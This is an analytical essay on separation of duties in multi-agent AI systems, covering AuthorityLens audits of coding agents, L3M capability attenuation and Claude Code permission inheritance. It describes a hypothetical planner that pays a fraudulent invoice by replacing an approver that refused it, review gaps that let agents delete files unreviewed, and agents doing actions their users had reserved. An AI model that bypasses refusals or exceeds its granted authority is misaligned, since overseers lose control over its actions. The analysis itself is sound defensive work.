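Nash and Poland studied a commercial security device that, as Simon and Zurko describe it, required an authorising officer from each of two separate groups for every transaction. The company chose one or two officers from each group every day, and the device kept the manager who chose them from acting as one of them. The documentation suggested that small companies could let one person do both jobs. In a team that a planner designs, that exception is the norm, because the planner chooses the officers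 and also writes what they are to consider.

Sandhu came closest to this problem when he considered having programs, instead of people, decide whether to approve a cheque. He wanted a separate program for each of the three steps, with no one programmer able to modify all of them. He rejected another view at the time, which was that a single program could do all three steps if its programmer did not use it in production. A planner meets neither condition, because it writes the prompts that play the part of the programs for all three steps and also runs them in production.

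The last assumption, that each party has something to lose, fails for subagents. A subagent usually ends when it returns its result, and no one can dismiss or prosecute it. Deterrence can still affect the people who deploy the system, but not the approver at the moment of approval. However, a subagent can't keep stolen money either. With a planner, the dangers more likely than theft are a mistake, manipulation by an outsider, or pushing too hard to finish the job.

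### One invoice with a new bank account

Suppose the company has put a two-party rule into the harness, so the payer's bank tool works only on a draft that one agent prepared and a different agent approved. One of the 400 invoices is for €18,400 from Hallam Paper, a regular supplier, and lists a new bank account that belongs to a fraudster.

1. The planner creates a preparer and tells it to use the bank details on each invoice. The preparer drafts a payment of €18,400 to the new account.
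2. The planner creates an approver and shows it the draft, the supplier's earlier payments and the company's payment policy. The policy requires a phone call before the first payment to a new account. The approver finds no record of a call and refuses.
3. The planner treats the refusal as a failed subtask, much as it would treat a crash. It creates another approver, with a narrower instruction: approve every draft in which all the fields are complete.
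4. All the fields are complete, so the new approver approves the draft.
5. The harness finds two different agents in the record, and the payer sends the money.

No agent broke the two-party rule, and the second approver followed its instruction correctly. The planner could produce this outcome without malice if it gave more weight to clearing the backlog than to the reason for the refusal.

The formula shows where the protection went. The task needs P = {draft, approve, transfer}. Define an agent's reach as its own permissions plus those of every agent that it can create, instruct or replace:

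| Agent | Permissions held | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | draft | draft |
| Approver | approve | approve |
| Payer | transfer | transfer |
| Planner | none | draft, approve, transfer |

The team satisfies even a three-person rule when judged by the permissions each agent holds, but it fails a two-person rule when judged by reach, because reach(planner) = P. The planner is the only party that decides, although it cannot act on any payment itself.

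Reach measures the worst case, in which every subordinate complies. A finance director has the same reach over an accounts department as a planner has over its subagents, and auditors do worry about managers who override controls. But the department still counts as more than one person because its staff know things the director didn't tell them, such as Hallam Paper's usual account. They may also face consequences for approving a fraud, and replacing them takes time. A team of subagents comes closer to the worst case because the planner controls most of what they know about the task and can replace them with almost no effort.

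Replacement alone can do a lot of damage. Suppose each new approver would reject the Hallam draft with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n approvers accepts it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each approver independently has a 10% chance of approving a draft, the chance that at least one of ten approves it is 65%. Ten is the number of attempts the planner had in the AOrchestra experiments. Copies of one model reading the same draft would often object to the same thing, so real refusals wouldn't be independent, which would lower the figure. A planner that rewrites the prompt after each refusal would raise it.

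Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, quotes an industry analysis which says that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. Jing's own study leaves collusion between agents out of scope.

A stricter rule about passing on permissions would at least make the problem visible. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which an agent can give permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself, and a new agent cannot start with more permissions than its parent has. Under that rule, a planner could create both the preparer and the approver only if it already had both permissions, and the ordinary two-person check would catch that. A check that compares only the permissions held finds nothing wrong with AOrchestra's planner, because that planner has no working tools of its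 own, even though having none looks safer.

### Tirole's supervisor

Economists have studied what happens when a supervisor and the person under supervision cooperate against their employer. The standard starting point is Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), whose model has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker's output is

x = θ + e

where θ is how productive the worker happens to be in this job, either high or low, and e is effort, which the worker dislikes. The worker knows θ, but the owner sees only x. A highly productive worker can therefore take things easy, produce what an unproductive worker would have produced with great effort, and collect the same pay.

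The owner hires the supervisor to find out θ. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of θ and sometimes learns nothing. The supervisor cannot forge proof but can hide it and report finding nothing, which is always believable.

Now suppose the proof shows high productivity, and hiding it would be worth R to the worker. The worker can offer the supervisor anything up to R to keep quiet. To get an honest report, the owner has to offer the supervisor a reward s for the proof, with

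s ≥ R

If concealment is worth €500 to the worker, a €300 reward for reporting won't stop the supervisor from taking a bribe. In Tirole's model, the owner loses nothing by considering only contracts that prevent such bribes, but these contracts are expensive. The owner can pay the supervisor more, or reduce the worker's gain from concealment by weakening the worker's incentives, which also reduces effort. Supervision still helps, though less than it would if the supervisor couldn't be bribed.

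Wages carry over least well to AI agents. An approver agent has no use for €500, so neither the bribe nor the reward has a direct counterpart. Training could serve a similar purpose by rewarding models for reporting faults, but that happens before the task, and a company that rents a model generally can't retrain it between invoices.

Tirole's treatment of evidence applies well to AI teams. Like Tirole's supervisor, an approver can leave a discrepancy out of its report, and the planner can leave the approver's warning out of the summary that reaches the company. The company then can't tell an omitted warning from a clean result. It can protect itself by requiring evidence that the team cannot forge, such as the bank's record of the account it last paid for Hallam Paper, and by treating missing evidence as a refusal.

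The company can also do the equivalent of reducing R by lowering what is at stake in a wrong approval, for instance by capping payments to new accounts or holding them for three days. This works no matter why the approver failed.

Agents are in one respect a harder case than Tirole's employees. His worker and supervisor start with different interests and need a deal before they will cooperate, which gives the owner a chance to outbid the worker. A preparer and an approver that take instructions from the same planner may not need a deal, because they are already working towards the same result. The owner in Tirole's model also writes both contracts, whereas in the invoice team the planner writes them.

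### When separate agents still help

Separate agents can still help when the planner chose all of them. The argument so far concerns a planner that decides badly, but many failures start in the agents below it. Narrow tools and separate contexts can contain those failures.

Ordinary mistakes are the easiest for a separate checker to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that readers get the amount wrong on 8 of the 400 invoices (2%), and a checker that opens the invoice itself misses one error in ten. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the cause of the readers' errors, fewer than one wrong amount should get through on average. A reduction of this kind justifies the second reading. But if the planner mistakenly tells both agents to trust whatever account is printed on the invoice, the second reading offers no protection against the forged invoices.

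Prompt injection resembles an older threat, the Trojan horse, which is a program that secretly acts with the permissions of the person who runs it. Simon and Zurko worried that a Trojan horse running under an authorising officer's login could submit both of the approvals that a transaction needed. They proposed making the officer confirm powerful actions separately. The quarantine rule for agents that read invoices has a similar effect, because an attacker who takes over a reader can falsify its output but still has to get the false data past a checker.

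L3M, by Eisenach and colleagues, applies this idea more widely. It separates the power to read private data from the power to send data out, and it has one model propose a risky action while another model, which has no tools, judges it. An attacker then has to compromise both. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same principle in 1975 as a lock with two keys, and they allowed for programs to hold the keys.

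The defence depends on four conditions. The failure has to start in a subagent and not spread to the planner, which is hard to ensure if the planner reads the invoices itself or receives free text from the agents that do. The harness, not the prompt, has to enforce the narrow tool lists. The checker needs evidence that did not pass through the agent it is checking. Finally, a refusal has to stay attached to the invoice, so that the planner cannot bypass it by creating another approver.

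A planner can meet the evidence condition by giving the checker the invoice file along with the reading, as the workflow for the 400 invoices did. It cannot bind itself to accept a refusal, because it can reverse in one step what it decided in the step before. The company has to put that restriction into the harness, where the planner can't change it. In the Hallam case, the restriction could simply be a note on the invoice that blocks payment until a person has phoned the supplier.

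## Does adding agents divide authority or copy it?

A second agent protects a payment if the payment needs both agents. If either agent can pay alone, the second one adds another way to send the money. A list of agents and their roles may look the same in both cases. Instead of relying on roles, Chen and colleagues' method, AuthorityLens (September 2026), identifies which groups of people and agents could bring about a given result.

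### Three banks and one compensation payment

An outcome in AuthorityLens is a completed result with a test for whether it happened, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. Requesting or approving a payment is not an outcome, because no money has moved yet.

An authority holder is any person or agent whose participation can help bring about an outcome. Software that applies fixed rules, such as a sandbox, is part of the configuration rather than a holder. The configuration is the settings and rules that stay the same throughout the measurement.

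A minimal sufficient coalition is a group of holders who can bring about an outcome together but could not if any one of them dropped out, so it never includes bystanders.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three banks that owe a client compensation. In bank A, the case handler has no access to payments, so no coalition exists. In bank B, the handler can pay directly and so forms a coalition of one. In bank C, the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve it, so the only coalition is the two together.

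The coalitions yield three measures. Let X be the list of outcomes, and let R be the outcomes on it that the configuration can reach. System Authority is the share of the list within reach:

v = |R| / |X|

Authority Separation is the average number of holders who must act together. If m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x, then

m̄ = (1 / |R|) × Σ m(x), summed over R

Each holder p also gets a score, which the paper calls Principal Authority. If d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes p, then

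a(p) = (1 / |X|) × Σ 1 / d(p, x), summed over X

A holder scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it cannot contribute.

The table applies the measures to the compensation payment, so the list has only one outcome. Bank D is an extra case, in which a second handler has the same direct access as the first.

| Bank | Minimal sufficient coalitions | System Authority | Authority Separation | Scores |
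|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | Undefined | Handler 0 |
| B | {handler} | 1 | 1 | Handler 1 |
| C | {handler, reviewer} | 1 | 2 | Handler 1/2, reviewer 1/2 |
| D | {handler 1}, {handler 2} | 1 | 1 | Handler 1, handler 1 |

Banks C and D each employ two people. Bank C divides the authority to pay between them, which Chen and colleagues call separation, and the original handler's score falls because that handler now needs a partner. Bank D gives the second handler a copy of the authority, which they call replication. The original handler's score stays at 1 because that handler can still pay alone.

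The scores in bank D add up to 2 by design. The Shapley value, a standard measure of power in game theory, divides a fixed total, so it would give each handler 1/2. That would be misleading here, because a handler who can empty an account alone is just as dangerous when a colleague can do it too.

A holder can have a positive score and still be avoidable. Suppose Ann can pay alone, while Ben and Cleo can pay only together. Ben and Cleo each score 1/2, although Ann can pay without either of them. The smallest coalition, here Ann alone, shows whether a review is compulsory.

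### Three coding agents, 599 outcomes

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent for the command line). Their 599 outcomes range from reading files to deploying software and changing business records. They inspected the source code of fixed product versions and carried out the operations in test environments with synthetic data, supplying any approvals themselves. For each of the 7,787 pairs of outcome and configuration, they looked for the smallest group that could succeed.

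| Configuration | Reachable outcomes | Need one holder | Need two | Need three | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask, Codex Auto (same figures) | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build, OpenCode Plan (same figures) | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
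| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit with model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan with model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

Codex's Full Access mode sounds as if it lets the system do much more, but it adds only two outcomes. What changes is who has to agree. In Ask mode the user reviews certain actions, and in Auto mode a model called Guardian does. Full Access removes the reviewer, so the share of outcomes that the main agent can reach alone rises from 53% to 100%. In Ask mode, that agent's score is

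(318 × 1 + 279 × 1/2 + 2 × 0) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764

The user's score is (279 × 1/2) / 599 = 0.233. In Full Access the agent scores 1.

Guardian is a reviewer with a read-only profile, but it can bring about 134 outcomes by itself. Most are reads, but it can also change the state of a running shell or cancel uncommitted database changes through an already open connection, because "read-only" restricts only what it can write to files. A company that appoints a checker should therefore measure the checker's authority too.

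OpenCode has a Build mode for writing code and a Plan mode for planning. The main agent in Plan mode can't use the ordinary file-editing tool, but it can still edit files by running shell commands or by starting a child agent of the Build type, which has the tool. The two modes reach the same 537 outcomes, and a single agent is enough to reach each one.

Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, but its version removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes drops from 552 to 76. One general tool can account for most of an agent's authority, so counting an agent's tools is a poor way to estimate what it can do.

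Gemini's model review is the clearest case of divided authority in the study. In Default mode, the user must confirm 473 outcomes, and Authority Separation is 1.857. Model review adds a model called Conseca to almost every route, whether or not the user must also confirm. Authority Separation rises to 2.837, while the set of reachable outcomes stays the same. Only 11 outcomes skip the review, because they finish before it happens.

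Some approvals that look compulsory can be avoided. Codex checks each new shell command for forced deletions, but it doesn't check text that the agent sends to an open shell session. An agent in Ask or Auto mode can therefore delete files in the project folder without review. The sandbox still blocks deletions outside the folder, so the agent needs the reviewer for those. OpenCode has a similar gap in its check on paths outside the project folder, and it has no sandbox to back up the check, so one agent can delete files there on its own. Chen and colleagues reported both gaps to the developers in September 2026. In the accounts department, the equivalent of the sandbox would be a limit set at the bank, which applies however the payment request is worded.

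### A child with its parent's score

A Codex agent that starts a child with the standard settings copies its authority to the child rather than dividing it. The child gets the same permissions, sandbox and reviewer as its parent, and in Ask mode it also gets the same score, 0.764.

Deleting a file outside the project folder shows why. Before the parent starts a child, the only coalition is {parent, user}. Afterward there are two:

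{parent, user} and {child, user}

Both need the user, but neither agent needs the other. With ten children, eleven agents score 0.764 each, and Authority Separation is still 1.467.

If the child had divided the parent's authority, the numbers would look quite different. Suppose every action by the parent also required the child's agreement. The 318 outcomes that needed one holder would need two, and the 279 that needed two would need three. The parent's score would drop to

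(318 × 1/2 + 279 × 1/3) / 599 = 252 / 599 = 0.421

and Authority Separation would rise to 2.467. Codex's children cause neither change.

Children in the other two products range from full copies to agents with no measured authority at all:

| Configuration | Main agent | Child agents |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build | 0.896 | General 0.896, Explore 0.896, Build child 0.896, Plan child 0.896 |
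| Gemini Default | 0.527 | Generalist 0.527, Investigator 0.115, CLI Help 0.000 |

The most surprising entry is Explore, which OpenCode's current documentation, *Agents*, describes as a subagent that searches and reads without editing files. In the version Chen and colleagues audited, Explore had no editing tool but had the shell, so it could reach everything the main agent could. The documentation covers a later version, and the score may have changed since the audit.

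Gemini's Investigator has a similar job but scores far lower because it gets only tools for reading and searching. Adding an agent therefore doesn't have to copy authority, provided the harness actually withholds all other tools.

A child agent can bypass a check that applies to its parent. OpenCode's main agent needs the user's approval to open a .env file, which often contains passwords, with the built-in reading tool. Its child agent Explore can use the same tool to open the file without approval. If that tool were the only way to read the file, starting Explore would cut the number of required holders from two to one. The study's totals don't reflect this difference, because the main agent can also read the file through the shell.

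Copying is also a common default. OpenAI says a new Codex child receives the sandbox and approval choices the user made during the session, even if its definition file sets different defaults. According to Google's documentation, a custom subagent in Gemini CLI inherits all of its parent's tools if it has no tool list of its own. Claude Code, which was not in the study, works similarly in one important case. Anthropic says that if the parent skips permission prompts, the child skips them too, and its definition file can't change that. These defaults save users from setting up every child separately, but a user who relaxes the rules for one trusted agent may also relax them for every agent it starts.

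*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent running with full access to the file system. Chen and colleagues found that a Codex agent with Full Access can delete a folder outside the project without the user's approval, but needs that approval in Ask mode.

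### Teams that can grow without limit

Because a planner may start a few child agents or thousands, Chen and colleagues group the holders of authority into classes. Two agents belong to the same class if they have the same permissions over the same resources and the same approval rules. Codex in Ask mode has two classes, agents and users, however many agents are running.

For each outcome, it is then enough to keep a few example teams. One shows the smallest coalition of all. For each class, another shows the smallest coalition that includes a member of that class. With k classes and n outcomes, the number of examples is at most

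(k + 1) × n

For Codex in Ask mode, that makes 3 × 599 = 1,797, and adding a thousandth child agent does not change this number. Chen and colleagues prove that these examples give exactly the same results as the full, possibly infinite, set of teams.

The individual scores also depend on the assumption that members of a class have equal opportunities. If one agent can bring about an outcome as part of a pair, every other agent in its class must be able to do so in some possible team, though perhaps with a different partner. System Authority and Authority Separation don't need this assumption.

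The proof also requires a finite set of classes, all of which the auditor has identified. This requirement is easier to meet for Codex, where the standard children are copies, than for a system whose planner chooses each subagent's tools. With the ten tools from the earlier example, the tool lists alone allow 1,024 classes, and the limit on examples rises to 1,025 × 599 = 613,975. That is a lot for a method that relies on reading source code and testing routes. A company could make the audit manageable by having the planner choose from five or six fixed tool sets instead of composing its own.

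### What the scores leave out

AuthorityLens measures what a team could do, but not how often it will do it. The MasDrift benchmark partly addresses the second question. Xu and colleagues gave teams 600 ordinary office tasks, each with some actions that the user had reserved. In one task, the agents had to check supplier payments and prepare a batch without issuing any payment before the user approved it, although the tool for issuing payments was available. No one attacked the agents or tried to trick them.

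Teams under a hierarchy of supervisors carried out reserved actions in 11.7% of tasks, compared with 0.7% for networks of equal agents and at most 1% for a single agent. AuthorityLens would probably rate all three arrangements alike on these actions, because in each one a single agent with the tool was enough to carry them out. The difference arose in the handovers, where agents passed on the task but often left out the user's restriction. The rate was 2.7% in hierarchies with one level of supervisors and 19.8% in those with three. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handovers, so depth may not fully explain the increase. However, the networks of equals completed only 86.1% of the tasks, while the hierarchies completed 97.1%.

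The choice of outcomes is a bigger problem for anyone using the published scores. Chen and colleagues chose the list and weighted every outcome equally. The list includes 28 text queries and calculations, such as sorting the lines of a file, but only two business commitments, such as finalising an order. The researchers describe equal weighting as a convention for comparison and allow for other weights.

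An average over such a list can be higher for the worse design. Suppose nine of ten outcomes are harmless and the tenth is a bank transfer. If only the transfer needs a second holder, Authority Separation is (9 × 1 + 2) / 10 = 1.1. If the nine harmless outcomes need a second holder and the transfer doesn't, it is (9 × 2 + 1) / 10 = 1.9. The second design scores much higher but is clearly worse, because one holder can make the transfer alone. An accounts department should write its own list, with entries such as "pay a supplier's new account", and check the smallest coalition for each serious outcome before looking at any average.

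The published figures for separation are also best cases, because if the auditors missed a shortcut, the real number of required holders can only be lower than they reported.

The score counts every reviewer as a full, separate holder of authority, regardless of how well they review. This includes a model that makes the same mistakes as the agent it reviews and a person who approves everything. As a result, Gemini CLI's Yolo mode with model review scores 1.993, oddly higher than the 1.857 for Default mode, in which the user confirms most outcomes. A company that replaced its employees' confirmations with a model's could improve its score without becoming any safer.

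For a team that designs itself, the most serious omission is the planner. Chen and colleagues treat creating a child agent as preparation, so a parent gets no credit for what its child later does. In the Hallam Paper case, a planner got a fraudulent invoice approved by replacing an approver that had refused it. The smallest coalition for that payment is {preparer, approver, payer}. Authority Separation is 3, each of the three agents scores 1/3, and the planner scores 0.

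The replacement approver doesn't change any of these numbers, because it adds a second coalition of the same size and the measures use only the size of the smallest one. A team with ten approvers therefore scores the same as a team with one, although a planner that can keep asking is much more likely to get approval. For such teams, an auditor should also calculate the scores by reach, which counts the subagents' permissions as the planner's own. The planner then forms a coalition by itself, and Authority Separation for the Hallam payment falls from 3 to 1.

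## Can a subagent be kept from holding more authority than it was given?

A harness can limit subagents' authority by enforcing attenuation, which means an agent may pass on its permissions unchanged or narrowed, but never widened. A Codex agent that copies its authority to a child follows this rule, and so does a planner that gives its invoice reader access only to the invoice folder. Under this rule, a planner without access to the bank cannot create a payer that has it.

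Attenuation works over any number of generations. Let G(a) be the grant of agent a, meaning the permissions that a receives at its creation. If the harness refuses to create a child unless

G(child) ⊆ G(parent)

then the child's own children also stay within the parent's grant, and so on down the tree. A reviewer who can't go through 90 trillion possible four-agent teams can read the planner's grant instead, because none of those teams can exceed it.

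The drawback is that the planner needs every permission its subagents will need. It must be able to pay in order to create a payer, so an attacker who takes over the planner also gets access to the bank. The company can avoid this by having a person create the payer outside the planner's tree.

Attenuation can be implemented with capability tokens, which are unforgeable values that stand for permission to do something specific, such as write to one folder. The harness carries out an operation only if the request comes with the right token. Eisenach and colleagues describe prompt injection as a case of the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate permissions. Tokens don't prevent the trick, but they limit the damage, because an agent that reads "you may now make transfers" in an invoice doesn't get a token for making them.

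### Why creating agents makes leaks hard to predict

Without a restriction such as attenuation, it can be impossible to work out who might end up with which permission. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved this in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model is a table with a row for each party and a column for each file or party. Each cell lists the rights that the row's party has over the column's file or party. Commands check the table for certain rights and, if they are present, add or remove rights, or create or delete parties and files. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not contain it. No algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a given right can leak.

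The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Each party stands for one cell on the machine's tape, the rights in the table record what is on the tape, and the commands imitate the machine's steps. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another party. The right leaks exactly when the machine halts, and Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will halt.

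With a fixed team, the table of which agent holds which permissions has a finite number of states, and a program could in principle check them all. Four agents and ten permissions give 2^40 possible tables, about a trillion. If a planner can always start another agent, the table can grow without limit and the search may never end.

The question can be answered for restricted systems such as take-grant systems, where rights move only along links that let one party take rights from another or grant rights to it. Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed in 1976 that a program can determine whether a right can leak in such a system in time proportional to the number of parties and links. When every party can act, one party can obtain another's right if a chain of links connects them, regardless of the links' direction.

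For a planner's team, this quick answer is usually that authority can spread beyond what was given. Suppose the planner can grant rights to the payer but can't take any from it. The planner creates a helper and gives the payer the right to grant rights to it. The payer then grants the helper its transfer right, and the planner takes that right from the helper. If the agents cooperate, every agent linked to the planner can gain the right to make transfers.

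Typed systems are more promising. *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) gives every party a permanent type at creation and fixes which types can create which. If the rules never delete rights and no type can create its own type, directly or through its descendants, a program can decide whether a right leaks, though this may take a very long time. For example, a planner could create readers and payers, but neither could create planners. The planner could still create any number of readers.

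These results have limited implications for present frameworks. Undecidability rules out a single algorithm that decides safety for all systems, but people can still prove that a particular system is safe, as the short argument for attenuation does. Claude Code's default limit of three layers makes creation acyclic if a general-purpose agent at each layer counts as a separate type. But Sandhu's result also requires a fixed list of types, and Claude can add a new definition file during a session. The result also requires a table that covers everything the agents can do, and the table is incomplete if an agent with a shell can find a password in a file and use it.

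### How L3M enforces attenuation

L3M, which Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon published on September 30, 2026, builds attenuation into the harness. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so their theorems are about checks in the code that runs. A person writes the grant at the top of the tree. Each new agent then goes through these steps:

1. An agent requests a child with certain permissions and a budget.
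2. The harness looks up the requesting agent's grant in a record that the agent can't edit. If the request goes beyond that grant, the harness refuses it entirely instead of trimming it to fit.
3. When the child starts, the harness creates a token for each permission in its grant and offers it only the tools that those tokens cover. A forbidden tool is simply missing from the child's list.
4. Whenever the child uses a tool, the code that makes the actual system call checks the token's scope again.

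A token's scope can be coarse. L3M's network token lists the hosts an agent may contact, so a token for the bank's website would not distinguish Hallam Paper's usual account from the fraudster's.

L3M treats budgets, which count model calls, like permissions. A parent agent can lend a subagent part of its own budget but can't create more. For example, a planner with 1,000 calls might lend 400 to a reader and 300 to a checker. It would then have 300 left, so the harness would refuse a further loan of 350.

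No agent can add to its own grant. If a malicious invoice causes the planner to try to give itself network access, the attempt fails because the file tools can't reach the grant. Eisenach and colleagues sensibly assume the worst, that such an attacker already controls everything the model tries to do. The attacker can still do whatever the grant allows, including making payments through a hijacked agent that is authorized to make them.

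### What the theorems prove and leave open

| Guarantee | What Eisenach and colleagues prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | A file tool can't name a path that leads out of the agent's folders | The proof covers the text of the path; the harness checks links between folders while running |
| Narrowing authority | At creation, a child's grant never exceeds its parent's; no agent grants to itself; the top grant bounds all descendants, with a small addition | Later grants follow different rules, and a person can grant anything |
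| Tokens | The harness creates tokens only for permissions in the grant | Checks during the build, not a proof, prevent forged tokens |
| Budget | After one batch of loans, the children's limits and the parent's remainder don't exceed the parent's limit | Later loans and returns |
| Self-written programs | An accepted program directly names only approved building blocks | No proof shows that these checks fully confine a malicious program |

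Two more theorems cover the review of irreversible actions and the undoing of file edits.

The "small addition" in the table covers an agent's own branches in the code repository and its own mailbox. The agent's stored grant doesn't list these, but the agent can share them with a child, so the child can have something that the top grant doesn't mention. Eisenach and colleagues found a concrete counterexample to the bound without this addition and proved a corrected bound, which adds each ancestor's own branches and mailbox to the top grant.

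A child can also gain more authority than its parent after creation. Suppose a planner creates a clerk, the clerk creates a reader, and the planner later gives the reader access to accounts that the clerk can't access. L3M checks this new grant against the planner's authority, because the planner issued it, and allows it. The planner's authority still limits what the reader can do, but the clerk's no longer does.

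L3M has rules for lending and recovering budget repeatedly, including one that returns a retired child's loan to its parent, but the proof of its budget theorem covers only a single batch of loans. This gap matters for teams that keep changing. For example, a planner that creates an approver, retires it after a refusal and creates another one repeatedly lends and recovers budget.

No theorem covers a whole session either. Each proof concerns one check, and Eisenach and colleagues argue informally that the checks work together. Their argument relies on the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and some other software working correctly. An agent with L3M's "wild" permission gets a shell outside the sandbox, where the confinement argument doesn't apply.

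### Programs that declare their permissions

L3M agents can write new tools for themselves. In many harnesses, this would let an agent easily bypass a list of permitted tools. L3M prevents this with types. A type describes what a piece of code accepts and returns, and the compiler rejects code that doesn't match its type. In L3M, the type also covers the kinds of access the code uses, such as reading files or contacting websites.

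Suppose the planner writes a program to find suppliers that share a bank account, and the program declares that it reads files. If its code also tries to contact a website, the compiler rejects the program. If the program compiles, L3M offers it to the planner only if the planner's own tokens cover the declared access. A person can see what the program may access from the declaration, without reading the rest of the code.

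These programs can't open a shell or call a model directly, but they can create subagents, subject to the same check against the grant. In one pattern, a program fetches a web page and gives it to a subagent with no access to the project's files or the network. The program asks a single question and turns any reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear" before passing it on. A malicious page can take over the subagent, but it can influence the main agent by at most

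log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits

per question, provided that timing and errors reveal nothing else.

This would work well for checking whether a document is an invoice. It is much less useful for extracting an 18-digit account number, which can carry about 60 bits (log₂ 10¹⁸). In the Hallam case, that number is all the fraudster needs to pass through.

### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work agents can still do under these restrictions. They used Claude Opus 5 throughout, with three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0.0. In the two configurations without a shell, each tool's effects were either reversible or limited in advance by a token.

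| Configuration | Tasks solved within three attempts | Tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 59.5% | 4.43 million |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.70 million |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 7.74 million |
| L3M without a shell or self-written programs | 24.3% | 6.17 million |

Removing the shell lowers performance substantially. Eisenach and colleagues point out that the restricted tools still achieve about two thirds of what the shell does, but the share is closer to half when measured by successful attempts (18 against 34). Self-written programs add only one task, 10 instead of 9, which could easily be chance.

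L3M with a shell also did worse than Claude Code. Eisenach and colleagues attribute this to a lack of tuning, which is plausible, since L3M used far more tokens for about the same number of model calls. But Claude Code's shell could reach the network, while L3M's was sandboxed, and the researchers selected tasks that Claude Code had typically finished within an hour.

The experiment measures only how much the restrictions hinder the agents' work, and Eisenach and colleagues rely on their proofs for security. The restrictions might hinder work in an accounts department less than these coding tasks suggest, because paying invoices rarely requires a general-purpose shell.

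### How Claude Code passes on permissions

Claude Code uses inheritance, which resembles attenuation but differs from it in both directions. A session's permission mode determines when Claude Code asks the user before acting. In `default` mode, it asks before most edits and commands, and in `acceptEdits`, it lets agents edit project files without asking. In `auto`, a model reviews riskier actions. `bypassPermissions` skips nearly all prompts, `plan` is for exploring before making changes, and `dontAsk` refuses anything that would need a prompt.

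A subagent's definition file can set a mode, but Anthropic says that the main conversation's mode decides whether that setting counts:

| Main conversation | Subagent |
|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto` | Same mode, whatever its file sets |
| `plan` | Stays in `plan`, with different rules for agent teams |
| `default` or `dontAsk` | The mode in its file, except `bypassPermissions`; `auto` only where available |

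A user therefore can't run the main conversation in `bypassPermissions` and put one risky subagent in `default`, although that would be a good use of attenuation. To restrict the subagent, the user has to shorten its tool list or add a rule that denies certain actions. Anthropic says such rules apply even in `bypassPermissions` mode.

A subagent can have more freedom than the main conversation. If the main conversation is in `default` mode, a subagent whose definition file sets `acceptEdits` can edit files without the permission prompts that the main agent would need. The file can also connect the subagent to its own MCP servers, which are outside services that provide tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The main conversation doesn't get those tools.

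This would break the attenuation rule, but it has a legitimate use. The payer could have the bank's tool without the planner holding it. The protection is limited, though, because the planner can still start the payer and tell it what to pay.

Permissions can also spread upwards. When a background subagent asks for approval and the user grants it for the session, Claude Code applies that approval to the whole session, including the main conversation. A user who meant to trust only that subagent with a command may have approved it for the other agents too.

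Claude Code is stricter with plugins, the packages of extensions that users install. It ignores any permission mode, MCP servers, or hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) set in a plugin's subagent files. Anthropic cites only "security reasons." A likely reason is that the user did not write these files and may never have read them, so without this restriction a plugin could add a subagent that edits files without asking.

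Despite the restriction, a plugin can still add servers or hooks in separate files, and these apply whenever the plugin is on, not only inside one subagent. A user can also copy the subagent's file into a personal or project folder, where Claude Code supports all three settings, though this at least requires the user to decide to do it.

Project files used to provide a similar route. The settings in a downloaded project could specify `bypassPermissions` as the default mode for the main conversation, and every subagent would have inherited it. Anthropic says Claude Code has ignored such settings since September 1, 2026.

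### The workflow permissions that Anthropic documented wrongly

In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation made subagents in dynamic workflows seem more restricted than they were. It stated that they always ran in `acceptEdits` mode, whatever the session's mode. PromptArmor, a company that monitors risks in AI products, tested Claude Code 2.1.168 and found that the subagents instead inherited the session's mode, including `auto` and `bypassPermissions` (*Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs*).

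In `acceptEdits`, a subagent can edit files in the project and run a few file commands without asking. In `bypassPermissions`, it can also run other shell commands, contact outside servers and change files elsewhere on the computer. PromptArmor's *What is the risk of Claude Dynamic Workflows?* points out that organisations may have approved workflows believing that the subagents had limited access. Anthropic was due to turn workflows on by default on June 8.

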